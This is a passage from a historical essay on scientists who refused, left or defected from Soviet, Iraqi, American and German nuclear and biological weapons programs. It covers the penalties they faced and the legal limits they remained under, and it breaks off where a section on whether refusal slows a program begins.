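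In May 1968 Sakharov finished an essay calling for intellectual freedom and for the Soviet and Western systems to grow closer. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, had the physicist Yuli Khariton ask him to withdraw it. Khariton read it and told him the content was awful. Sakharov refused, and in July a Dutch newspaper and then The New York Times published the essay. Soon Khariton told him that the minister did not want him back at the Installation, the closed city where he had worked for nineteen years. "You're to remain in Moscow for the time being," Khariton said, which Sakharov considered "tantamount to being fired".

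The authorities barred him from military research but let him continue in physics, and in May 1969 he returned to the Lebedev Physical Institute to work on pure theory. They treated him more harshly as he turned to human rights. According to sakharov.space's *Civic Activity*, the KGB decided in April 1970 to spy on him, and a press campaign against him began in August 1973, when forty members of the Academy signed a letter condemning him. In 1975 the government would not let him travel to Norway to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. In January 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, it banished him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and kept him there until December 1986.

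The Soviet state exiled Sakharov more than eleven years after removing him from secret work, so the exile was not a punishment for leaving the weapons program. Until then he had been free to live in Moscow, despite everything he knew about Soviet bombs.

The state punished people without Sakharov's reputation much more harshly for doing much less. Time includes Sakharov's account of a driver from Dushanbe who got three years in a labor camp for mailing the 1968 essay to a friend. The physicist Boris Altshuler, whose doctoral thesis Sakharov had examined, had to work as a street cleaner from 1982 to 1987 because he had helped Sakharov and other dissidents. Kapitsa, by then in his eighties, appealed to Andropov on Sakharov's behalf, arguing that the state should not judge people of great talent as it judged ordinary people, although it already roughly made that distinction.

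### Hussain al-Shahristani

Al-Shahristani also thought his importance would protect him. He had studied in London and Toronto and was chief scientific adviser to Iraq's atomic energy organization when Saddam Hussein became president in 1979. Saddam wanted nuclear weapons. Al-Shahristani told a journalist that he objected because building them would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq had signed (Fisk 1997, *Iraq's chamber of horrors*). Saddam replied that al-Shahristani was a scientist and should leave politics to him.

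On December 4, 1979, security officers called al-Shahristani out of a board meeting and handcuffed him. Less than an hour later he was in a torture chamber, where four men tortured him in shifts for twenty-two days. When his wife, Bernice, first saw him again, thirty-nine days after the arrest, she did not recognize him. Military intelligence officers had moved into the family's house.

It is unclear whether the police arrested al-Shahristani for refusing to build a bomb. He was a practicing Shia and had also complained to colleagues about the arrest and execution of Shia Muslims. He told Fisk that the interrogators pressed him about subversive activities and confronted him with a prisoner who had seen him at the mosque. Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* gives the reason for his arrest as an alleged connection with Dawa, a banned Shia party. Later biographies,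 such as the World Economic Forum's *Hussain Al Shahristani*, mention only the bomb. So does his 2012 award acceptance speech, printed in the Iraq Britain Business Council newsletter *Shahristani Honoured At Top Freedoms Awards Ceremony* (2012), in which he describes a simple choice between working on the weapon and facing the consequences. The regime may not have clearly separated his refusal from his alleged subversion.

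What happened next is clearer. The authorities moved him to a comfortable palace, where Saddam's half-brother Barzan, a senior intelligence official, asked him to build a bomb that would let Iraq reshape the Middle East. Savill's *Iraqi scientist delivers testimony of terror* dates the request to the summer of 1981, a few weeks before the war with Iran, but that war began in September 1980, so the date is probably a year late. Al-Shahristani said he lacked the training to make a bomb. Barzan told him that anyone unwilling to serve his country did not deserve to live, and al-Shahristani replied that he had a different idea of service. He then spent ten years in solitary confinement. Whatever the reason for his arrest, he could have ended his imprisonment by agreeing to work on the bomb.

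Iraq damaged its nuclear program by arresting two of its scientists. When the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar complained about his colleague's arrest, Saddam had him arrested too. The Arms Control Association says the loss of the two men, followed by the war with Iran, made an already dysfunctional program worse, and that the program lacked direction by the time Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981. But Jafar returned to work after his release and led Iraq's secret effort to enrich uranium. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was within a few years of a weapon.

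Al-Shahristani escaped during that war or just after. A prisoner who brought his food had access to a security officer's car, and the two drove it out through four gates. Mail & Guardian's *From prisoner to prime minister* (2004) puts the escape in March 1991, which fits the eleven years and three months he says he spent in prison. He collected his family and fled through Kurdistan to Iran, where he ran an aid organization for Iraqi refugees. After Saddam's fall he became oil minister and then deputy prime minister. An online profile, *Hussain Al-Shahristani*, lists him as president of Pugwash, the organization Rotblat helped to found.

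### Oppenheimer and Qian Xuesen

The United States did nothing comparable to its scientists who refused weapons work. The two men it most famously punished in the early Cold War, both by exclusion, had done a great deal of weapons work and had not refused to do more.

J. Robert Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb as an adviser, but he went on advising the government after Truman approved it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secret information. Lewis Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, offered to let him resign quietly as a consultant, but he chose a hearing. The charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives, the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He was accused of discouraging other scientists from working on it.

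A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It could only recommend whether he should keep his security clearance and could not send him to prison, since this was not a trial. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against him. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority cited his character and associations and did not rely on his views about the hydrogen bomb.

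Bethe testified that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer would never discuss policy with him, because the president had forbidden the advisers to explain their reasons. When Bethe showed Oppenheimer the public statement that he and other physicists were preparing, Oppenheimer gave no opinion, as far as Bethe could remember. Bethe also argued that giving unpopular advice could express loyalty.

Bethe kept his clearance even though he had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and attacked it in print, while Oppenheimer, who had stayed inside and followed the rules on secrecy, lost his. Oppenheimer had more influence and more enemies than Bethe, and his past associations gave those enemies something to use against him. A physicist who watched this might reasonably have concluded that arguing from inside was riskier than staying away.

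Oppenheimer lost his access to secrets, and with it any say in nuclear policy, but he kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and remained free to write and lecture. In December 2022, fifty-five years after his death, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

Exclusion did more damage in the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military on missiles during and after the war. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance over an allegation, which he denied, that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. Most rocket research was secret, so he could no longer do much of his work, and he decided to go to China.

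The government then stopped him from leaving. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks that September. Afterward he could teach at Caltech but could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. Officials ordered his deportation as a former Communist, yet they would not let him go while his knowledge might still help China. The restrictions lasted five years, until the United States released him in 1955 during talks with Beijing over Americans held in China. He sailed that September.

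Within a year or so Qian was leading China's new missile research organization. China tested a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Qian was not a defector in the sense used here, because the Americans had pushed him out of their program years before he went. Some of what he knew in 1950 was surely out of date by 1955, but he could still train engineers, choose between designs and organize a laboratory. He would have kept those abilities however long the Americans made him wait. With early Soviet help, China would probably have built missiles without him, though it might have taken longer.

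Qian's detention resembles Kapitsa's in 1934. Both governments kept a scientist from leaving because of what he could do for another country. The Soviet government gave Kapitsa an institute to work in, but the American government barred Qian from the work that made him valuable.

### What an American leaver still owes

Someone who leaves a secret American program freely, as Condon and Felix Bloch did, is still subject to several controls, most of which restrict what they may disclose rather than where they may work.

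People with access to classified information sign an agreement to keep it secret for life, even after they resign, unless the government declassifies it. Nuclear weapons have a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the material for them, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released it. Disclosing such data in order to injure the United States can carry a life sentence.

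Unusually, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside the government, without anyone having to classify it. Lawyers call it "born secret". A physicist who left Los Alamos and then had a new idea about bomb design in his university office could not freely publish it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block an article on the hydrogen bomb in The Progressive, a magazine, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

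Former insiders may also have to submit their writing for review before publication. In an early example from the spring of 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission had *Scientific American* stop printing an issue with Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, cut several passages from the article and burn about 3,000 copies of the magazine. The publisher protested that the information was already public. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a review requirement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets, but Snepp still had to hand over his earnings from it.

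Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave opinions alone. An American scientist who quits a weapons program can therefore say he thinks the weapon is immoral, which Rotblat couldn't do after security officers produced their dossier on him. But if the program's existence is classified, a scientist can't announce that he has quit it without disclosing a secret.

Losing a clearance bars a scientist from classified jobs, but not from universities, hospitals or ordinary companies. Nobody has a legal right to a clearance. Losing one might make little difference to a nuclear physicist who wanted to teach, as most did after 1945, but it shut Qian out of most of his field.

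The state could also keep a scientist from traveling abroad. In June 1945 Condon was about to leave for a scientific celebration in Moscow when the State Department took back his passport at General Groves's request. He had left the bomb project four months earlier but still knew about it. In the 1950s the department also refused passports to people because of their politics. One was the chemist Linus Pauling, who missed a 1952 meeting in London about his own work. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *Kent v. Dulles* that the secretary of state had no authority to deny passports because of people's beliefs or associations. The ruling made it much harder for officials to punish a scientist this way, though they could still refuse passports on other grounds.

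### Whether a government can make a civilian work

In the United States, a civilian can refuse or quit a weapons job. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws that punished workers for quitting. An employer can sometimes sue for breach of contract, but courts will not order a scientist back to work.

Soldiers do not have this freedom. The Supreme Court upheld military conscription in 1918, and during the Second World War the Army assigned drafted technicians and young scientists to Los Alamos and Oak Ridge as part of its Special Engineer Detachment. Anyone in that unit who walked out would have been a deserter. This is why Groves's plan to give the Los Alamos scientists Army commissions mattered. Robert Bacher, the physicist who had reported the doubts at MIT about the bomb, accepted his post on the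 understanding that he would resign the day the laboratory became military, which it never did.

Roosevelt asked Congress in 1944 for a national service law that would have let the government assign civilians to war work, but Congress did not pass one. Britain had gone further with an act of May 1940 that put people's services and property at the government's disposal, and the minister of labour could direct people to particular jobs. Max Born still turned down the British bomb project without any known penalty, so having the power to compel work did not mean that officials would use it on a physics professor. The Quaker who worked with Rotblat in Liverpool was in a weaker position, since the authorities had already assigned him there.

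Congress came closer to compelling defense work with the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of their other business, but it exempts employment contracts. A company might have to take the government's order, but its scientists could still resign.

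## Leaving biological weapons programs, East and West

An American who quit a weapons program had to keep its secrets, but he could say that he thought the weapon was wrong. A Soviet biologist could not even say that his program existed, because the Soviet Union had ratified a treaty banning biological weapons and denied to other governments that it had such a program. Two senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, nevertheless left the country and described the program to Western officials.

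### Why a Soviet objector had to go abroad

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, and the Soviet program violated it from then on. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, calls this possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. The convention had no inspectors, because American and Soviet negotiators had dropped the verification clauses from Britain's original draft. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. A scientist inside the program who objected to it therefore had no independent body to turn to, and no Soviet newspaper would have printed his objections.

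Many of the scientists may not have known that a treaty banned their work. *Pravda* announced that the convention had come into force but omitted the articles setting out what it banned. The Defense Ministry told its own scientists about the convention and assured them that the Americans were cheating. Scientists at Biopreparat, the program's civilian front, later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention.

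Biopreparat also used two cover stories. It told outsiders that its institutes did civilian research, and told many of its own staff that they were working on defenses against germ warfare. At Vector, the virus institute near Novosibirsk in Siberia, only about 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the real purpose was offensive. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, scoffed at the idea that anyone could have failed to guess. But a guess was a poor basis for refusing, and asking around to confirm it would have attracted the attention of the KGB, which kept two departments in every institute.

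The state also decided who could go abroad, and relatives usually stayed behind when it let someone travel. A biologist might have found harmless work inside the country, as Lev Landau did when he got out of nuclear weapons work after Stalin's death. That would have eased his conscience but would not have exposed the program. Anyone who wanted to stop the program had to reach a foreign government, and had to do so in person to answer its questions.

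### Vladimir Pasechnik

Pasechnik trained as a physicist in Leningrad and studied the biological uses of polymers. According to *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001), he wanted to develop new antibiotics and find treatments for incurable diseases. In 1974, when he was 37, the authorities offered him his own institute in the city, with about 400 staff and an unlimited budget for Western equipment. The institute was part of Biopreparat, but he believed the post was civilian.

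The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) says that Pasechnik grew suspicious when the military posted biological warfare officers to the institute. He gave his first interview to Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*. He said that nobody had ever told him directly what the institute was for, and that he learned the program's aims from top-secret documents he received as director.

He stayed after he found out. At first he told himself that the Soviet Union had to keep up with similar work in the United States. When he could no longer believe this, he tried to move the institute toward medicine. The authorities refused to let him test a compound the institute had developed against cancer, and used it in the weapons work instead. Many of his colleagues were less troubled, and told him that the job was well paid and that "there is no reason for us to change it".

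Pasechnik told Urban that he defected because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop it. He also said that he learned about the convention only after he had left, so the work's illegality can't have been his reason. He said this in 1993, when the British government first let him speak, and because he had run a weapons institute, he had reason to stress his disgust. But he had tried to change the work before he left, and leaving meant parting from his family for an unknown time, so there is no strong reason to doubt him.

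He began planning his escape in 1988, according to Saxon, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In 1989 he volunteered to complete a purchase from a French maker of laboratory equipment, and the authorities allowed him to go to Toulouse to sign the contracts. He contacted the British embassy in Paris.

The accounts differ on nearly everything else about the escape. Saxon wrote that the scientist telephoned the embassy, while The Times reported that he slipped away from his KGB minder and went there in person. Most accounts place the escape in France, but Urban, who had interviewed him, wrote that he defected on a business trip to Britain. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, in The Irish Times, says he was at a scientific conference. Saxon took his version from a 1994 book on espionage, and the British officials who knew the details had little reason to publish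 them.

Intelligence officers took him to London and questioned him for months. He then worked for ten years at the Centre for Applied Microbiology and Research, a public health laboratory at Porton Down, next to the station where Britain had once worked on germ weapons. Afterward he founded a company, Regma, to develop treatments for tuberculosis and other diseases. Defecting gave him the medical career he had wanted in Leningrad. His wife and children could join him only in stages during the 1990s.

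In the fall of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and Pasechnik offered the British government his research on the disease. He died of a stroke on November 21, aged 64. The local authorities ruled that he had died of natural causes and held no inquest.

Pasechnik's son Nikita believes that Russian agents poisoned his father. He told AFP so in *UK poisonings leave Soviet defector's family in fear*, after the March 2018 nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in nearby Salisbury. Nikita said that doctors could not explain the stroke and had found an unusual number of clots, and that his father had worried about being a target. Other relatives were too frightened to speak publicly. Nikita's evidence is thin. He said his suspicions had grown after another Russian exile was poisoned in 2006. A source familiar with the case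 noted that strokes are fairly common. Pasechnik was not on the list of 14 Russia-related deaths that the British government had promised to re-examine. The Russian embassy called the death mysterious and cited Nikita's doubts against the British.

### Ken Alibek

Alibek was a doctor from Kazakhstan and an army colonel. He joined the program in 1975 and became first deputy director of Biopreparat in 1988. In his memoir *Biohazard*, he writes that for a long time he saw no contradiction between a doctor's oath to preserve life and preparing for mass murder.

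Part of the explanation may be that he believed the Americans were doing the same. In late 1991 he visited the United States with a Soviet delegation to inspect the sites of the program Nixon had ended, and found them abandoned. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* he recalled that General Yevstigneyev, who ran the military side of the Soviet program, had threatened to fire his own subordinates on the trip if they found no evidence of an American program. When Alibek returned to Moscow, his superiors asked him to write a report confirming that the American program existed, and he refused.

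The United States had encouraged this belief before the convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes work by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says the US government ran a covert operation in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". They think the operation may have reinforced Soviet suspicions, though none of the available Politburo documents mentions it. If it did reinforce them, it also gave scientists such as Pasechnik and Alibek a reason to keep working.

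Alibek resigned from the army in January 1992 and gave up his scientific and administrative posts in February. The Soviet Union had just dissolved, and he describes no punishment for resigning. He had already left the program by resigning, as an American might have, before he fled with his family to the United States that fall and told officials there what he knew. He says that he would have become a major general if he had stayed. That was a sacrifice, but a smaller one than in 1989, because by 1992 the program was losing money and political protection.

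American officials debriefed him at length. He began speaking publicly in 1998 and published *Biohazard* the next year. He taught at George Mason University in Virginia, worked for companies that did biodefense research for the federal government, and later spent several years at a university in Kazakhstan. In public he mostly warned about terrorism. "Biological terrorism is unfortunately our future," he told The Independent. He was well qualified to say so, but he also had a financial interest, because the government would fund more of this research if it thought the danger was greater.

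Leitenberg and Zilinskas dispute some of what Alibek said about the weapons. They interviewed many people who had worked in the Soviet program and, with Jens Kuhn, wrote its fullest history, published in 2012. Alibek had claimed that the Soviet Union prepared intercontinental missiles to carry biological weapons, but Carus reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded no such warhead ever entered service. Alibek had apparently not mentioned one in his debriefings, and American intelligence analysts did not believe it existed. Leitenberg also rejects Alibek's suggestion that the Red Army used disease as a weapon against the Germans near Stalingrad in 1942.

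Alibek told Frontline that the weapons were meant for large American cities, but when he named New York, Los Angeles and Chicago he said "we can assume", so he may not have seen a list of targets. Carus writes that almost nothing is known about how the Soviet military intended to use its biological weapons, and he finds it hard to believe that such a huge program produced as few weapons as the history describes. Alibek's account of Biopreparat itself is more reliable, because he helped run it and his description agreed with Pasechnik's.

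### What the defections changed

Western intelligence services had suspected the Soviet Union for years of running a secret biological weapons program. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but Western experts suspected a laboratory leak. Christopher Davis, who worked on the subject for British defense intelligence, says in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that his colleagues already had "quite a lot of the bones" of the program but little detail. He adds that academics were often skeptical of what they did say.

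According to The Irish Times, officials treated Pasechnik with caution at first because they knew little about him. Davis remembers his heart sinking when he read one of the early reports, because it described weapons intended to decide a whole war by attacking civilian populations. Over the following months, Pasechnik described a network of institutes hidden behind a civilian organization. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* dates Western knowledge of the program's full size to his defection and Alibek's.

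The information reached Margaret Thatcher and President George Bush, and in May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested to the Soviet foreign ministry and asked to settle the matter quietly. Biopreparat and the officials in charge of weapons development drafted the reply, and Alibek took it to the foreign ministry. Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, told Alibek he knew that nothing in the reply was true.

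That same month Lev Zaikov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defense industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a three-page memorandum about the program. Gorbachev still told Western leaders that he would look into the allegations, or that there was no such program. In 1993 Urban found it hard to believe that Gorbachev did not know. The memorandum, which became public later, contained some false information but shows that Gorbachev knew at least the outline of the program.

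Gorbachev agreed to inspections, and in January 1991 a small British and American team visited four institutes, including Pasechnik's. Davis, who was on the team, recalls long speeches, implausible answers and thoroughly cleaned laboratories. In one dark test chamber the hosts said the light didn't work, and when a colleague passed Davis a flashlight, a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go. At Vector the staff stopped the tour for about an hour while they telephoned their superiors to ask how to answer questions about smallpox. The visits let the inspectors compare what they saw with what Pasechnik had told them, though the Soviets did not confess.

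In April 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that there had been an offensive program and banned further work. That August, according to a letter that Urban obtained, the British foreign secretary and the acting American secretary of state told their Russian counterpart that they believed parts of the program were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. By then, another scientist from Pasechnik's institute had defected. In September the three governments agreed on more inspections, which continued until 1994 and then lapsed in arguments over rules and reciprocal visits. The main Defense Ministry laboratories never opened to foreigners. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, reports that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials again claimed that the program had been purely defensive.

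Alibek gave Pasechnik most of the credit for ending the Soviet program. According to The Times, he told the people who questioned him that Pasechnik's revelations had prompted Gorbachev to end it, and he told Frontline that Western pressure in 1989 began its dismantling. But the Politburo was already discussing the destruction of the weapons in November 1986, because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors. Alibek recalled preparing for inspectors' visits starting around then, and he believed that the stockpiles were gone by the end of the 1980s. Research continued throughout. Pasechnik's defection probably made it much harder for Moscow to continue the research secretly, but the collapse of the Soviet state and its budget probably did more to shrink it.

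Biopreparat could replace Pasechnik as a manager but could not undo what he had told the British. His absence had little visible effect on his own institute, where the new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, had run the test chamber. When Urban visited in December 1992, Sventitsky told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe Sventitsky.

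Secrecy still limited what a defector could reveal. Zilinskas writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to learn about top-level decisions, so neither Pasechnik nor Alibek could say for certain why the leadership had started the program or when it would have used the weapons.

Their disclosures were also slow to reach the public. The British and American governments did not want to weaken Gorbachev, and later Yeltsin, by embarrassing them. The British press did not print Pasechnik's name until January 1993, more than three years after he defected, and Alibek waited six years to speak publicly. By going to foreign governments, both men let those governments decide what to publish and when.

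### The staff who drifted away

The defectors were a tiny fraction of the scientists who eventually left. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* of the 2012 history, puts the whole program at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Besides Pasechnik and Alibek, only a few others are known to have defected. One was Sergei Popov, a biologist who left in 1992 after working at both Vector and Obolensk, the main bacterial institute near Moscow.

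After 1991 the Russian government could no longer pay for an organization of that size, and staff left in large numbers. Obolensk lost about half its employees between 1990 and 1996. The institutes often could not pay their staff, so people had reason to leave even if they did not object to the work.

Nobody seems to have kept a full record of where Biopreparat's thousands of employees went. In 1999 *Nuclear blindness*, an article on the Soviet and Iraqi programs, still listed their fate as an open question. Most appear to have stayed in Russia, in civilian research or in jobs outside science, and others emigrated to the West. Alibek told Frontline that thousands were unemployed or underemployed, and that this was the greatest danger because some might sell what they knew.

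Iranian representatives tried hard to recruit scientists at Vector and Obolensk in 1997, after a Russian trade fair in Tehran. But only about ten or twelve scientists are known to have gone to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four main institutes. About half settled there, and the others went on short contracts that Russian officials knew about. Other cases may have gone undetected, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that analysts continued to worry about recruitment. Even so, the feared exodus to hostile states was small compared with the number of people who lost their jobs.

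Western governments had tried to prevent it. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began paying former weapons scientists for civilian research in 1994. Biopreparat was looking for civilian work too, and its scientists boasted to Urban that they could make a cancer drug at a fraction of the Western cost. He thought Biopreparat's history of secrecy and inefficiency would make it a poor competitor.

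Some of the most senior people never left. Lev Sandakhchiev ran Vector through its weapons work and stayed in charge until the year before he died at 70, according to the Los Angeles Times' *From bioweapons lab, a formula for peace*. Unlike a defector, a director who stayed could give foreign visitors access to the buildings and the people still working there, but he could also decide what the visitors saw.

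The program lost far more workers to these quiet departures than to defection, but they came too late to reveal that the program existed. They did help historians, because some former Biopreparat scientists stayed in Russia and, Zilinskas writes, described their work in memoirs and interviews. Such disclosures would have been treason in 1989, and became safe only because the state had since admitted, at least for a while, that the program existed.

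### Theodor Rosebury

Western biologists could usually return to their universities. Vogel's dissertation on the American program shows how closely it depended on such scientists. Leading civilian microbiologists organized the wartime research and staffed Camp Detrick, and the profession kept its ties with the military well into the Cold War.

One of these scientists was Theodor Rosebury, a Columbia University bacteriologist who headed Detrick's laboratory for airborne infection during the war. He left in 1945, as many others did, but not in protest, and the program continued without him. In a 1963 essay on medical ethics, he compared the wartime work to fighting a fire, an emergency that seemed to justify getting dirty and that ended with the war.

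Rosebury then wrote publicly about biological warfare, which no Soviet biologist could have done. In 1947 he published a scientific monograph on research done at Detrick, and in 1949 a book for the general public, *Peace or Pestilence*, subtitled "Biological Warfare and How to Avoid It". He argued that the danger called for international agreement and open discussion, and that military secrecy was keeping the public from understanding it. He continued to work as a scientist and became an authority on the bacteria that live on the human body.

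After the war, the Soviet biological weapons program drew heavily on Rosebury's books, which were more useful to it than the documents and prisoners the Red Army had captured from Japan's program. A scientist who wants to warn the public about a weapon has to show that it might work, and the same evidence can encourage another government to build it. Rosebury may still have been right to publish, because the Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s and also learned a good deal from papers the American program released. But his case suggests that openness about a secret weapon does not always hold back its development.

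### Frank Olson

Frank Olson was a bacteriologist in Detrick's Special Operations Division, a secret unit that worked with the CIA. On November 19, 1953, at a meeting in rural Maryland, the CIA chemist Sidney Gottlieb had LSD put into the after-dinner drinks without telling Olson or several of his colleagues. Olson came home withdrawn and anxious. He told his wife he had made a terrible mistake, and the following Monday he told his superior he wanted to leave the work.

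Instead Olson's superior and Robert Lashbrook, a CIA officer, took him to New York to see a doctor who had experience with LSD. In the early hours of November 28, Olson went through the window of his hotel room, high above Seventh Avenue. Lashbrook, who was sharing the room, said the noise woke him.

Olson's family did not learn about the drug until 1975, when a presidential commission revealed that the CIA had given LSD to an Army employee who later died. President Gerald Ford apologized to them in person, and Congress granted them $750,000. The government said the drug had driven Olson to suicide. His son Eric came to believe that the CIA had murdered his father because he had moral doubts about his work and might talk. In 1994 the family had the body exhumed. James Starrs, the forensic scientist who led the examination, thought the injuries pointed to homicide, but not everyone on his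 team agreed. The Manhattan district attorney opened an investigation and brought no charges. Olson's sons sued the government in 2012, and a judge dismissed the case the next year, largely because it came too late and the family had already accepted a settlement.

Good evidence shows that Olson wanted to quit in the last week of his life, but his reasons are much less certain. He asked to leave only days after someone had secretly drugged him, and he may have been ashamed of how he had behaved at the meeting, ill, or appalled by something he had seen at work. The evidence that he had moral objections before the meeting comes mostly from relatives and a former colleague who spoke decades later, when they knew how he had died. If the CIA did kill him to keep him quiet, his would be the gravest known punishment of an American who tried to leave a weapons program. Because the evidence settles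 neither his motives nor whether the CIA killed him, his case is a poor example of either a scientist leaving for reasons of conscience or how the government treated such people.

### Did any Western scientist defect?

No Western scientist is known to have defected from a secret biological weapons program in order to expose it, as Pasechnik did. The closest case is Ehrenfried Petras, a West German microbiologist who crossed to East Germany in November 1968, but he was already an East German spy.

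Petras had worked for nearly nine years at the Institute of Aerobiology in the village of Grafschaft. Like Pasechnik's institute, it belonged to a civilian organization, but the Defense Ministry funded and in practice controlled it. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. Petras claimed on East German television, and then at an international press conference, that the institute was developing and testing biological and chemical agents for use in war. *Ehrenfried Petras, East German Spy* (Kirschner and Johannsen, 2012) describes this as part of a campaign by the Stasi, the East German secret police, to discredit West Germany. Six other scientists and engineers who crossed to East Germany in the same few months accused West Germany of developing nuclear weapons, and they were almost certainly spies as well.

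Two inspections of the institute, in 1969 and 1970, found nothing suspicious as far as is known. But Kirschner and Johannsen think Petras was not entirely wrong. They found that in 1967 the ministry had planned to produce small amounts of biological and chemical agents there for research, which the inspectors could not have known. Kirschner and Johannsen could not verify his claim that the research was offensive. His case is a reason for caution about defectors in general, because an intelligence service can invent or inflate a disclosure, though a spy can still be right about some of the facts. The British therefore had good reason to be careful with Pasechnik at first.

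East Germany looked after Petras and watched him. Staadt (2005), in *„Als Ratgeber teilte er sein Wissen mit vielen…“*, reports that the Stasi chose his new post at an institute of biophysics with some care. His supervisor, Karlheinz Lohs, was both the country's leading expert on chemical weapons and a reliable Stasi informer.

Western scientists had less need to defect. The United States publicly gave up its program in 1969, and before that a biologist who disliked the work could leave, as Rosebury did, or oppose it from outside. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the work at Detrick in 1963 while consulting for the government. He spent several years lobbying officials and organizing other scientists against biological weapons, and some of his arguments reached the White House before Nixon's decision. If Davis is right that Nixon ended the program at its peak and for political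 reasons, it did not close for lack of willing scientists.

West German scientists could refuse too. In 1966 the country's federal auditors reported that university institutes would not work with dangerous substances, even on a small scale or to develop treatments for victims of chemical weapons. The auditors said this was because the substances were highly poisonous and the universities remembered the Nuremberg trials. The universities seem to have suffered little for refusing. An internal Defense Ministry document from the following year concluded that, since the universities did not want the work, useful results could come only from Grafschaft or another of the military's own institutes.

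## Does refusal slow a program?

The West German Defense Ministry could turn to its own institutes when the universities refused. Scientists considering refusing weapons work are often told, more generally, that someone else will do it if they won't.

### The replaceability argument

The argument that refusal does not slow a program assumes that other people can do the work, that the program will hire them, and that they will arrive in time. If all three are true, a scientist who refuses may have a clearer conscience, but the government gets the same weapon on the same date.

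Once the hydrogen bomb had a workable design, other people could do the work at Los Alamos, which tested its first device on schedule after Edward Teller left. The laboratory also hired replacements, adding theorists in 1950 while famous physicists were turning it down. However, the case of Qian Xuesen shows that a government can shut out someone it could use. Iraq is the best evidence that replacements may not arrive in time, because its nuclear program still lacked direction eighteen months after the arrest of Hussain al-Shahristani, although the war with Iran also contributed. The premises therefore look strongest for a large program in a country with many trained scientists, and weakest for a small program that depends on a few people.

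The argument also assumes that scientists matter to a program only through their work. Refusal can have at least four effects: it can delay the program, lower the quality of its work, warn the public, and change who remains inside. An equally good replacement who starts on time prevents the delay and the loss of quality, but does not stop the refuser from speaking out and may be less inclined to object when the program goes further than its founders intended.

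### How much delay?

How long refusals delay a program depends on who refuses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program needs 100 equally productive researchers, ten of them refuse, and replacing them takes six months. If output is proportional to staff, the program loses 10% of six months' work. The full team can make that up in 0.6 months, so the program finishes about eighteen days late.

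If those ten are the only available people who can do a step that everything else has to wait for, work may stop until their replacements arrive, so the same ten refusals could delay the program by up to six months. The delay would be shorter if the other ninety had useful work to do in the meantime. For instance, if they did not need the missing step until the end of the fourth month, the program would lose only two months.

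Most real cases probably fall between these two. Researchers are not equally productive, and if the missing tenth would have produced half the output, the delay would be three months. Teller made a similar point when he said that a dozen good scientists could be worth as much as hundreds of others. But large teams spend a lot of time coordinating, so losing a tenth of the staff may reduce output by less than a tenth.

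Scientists who refuse usually cannot tell whether their refusal will slow the program. In 1950 the hydrogen bomb program needed an idea, but nobody knew who would come up with it.

The example also assumes that replacements are available. When many scientists refuse for the same reason, fewer are left to replace them, so a collective refusal might slow a program even if individual refusals don't. American scientists tried a collective refusal in 1985.

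### The pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative

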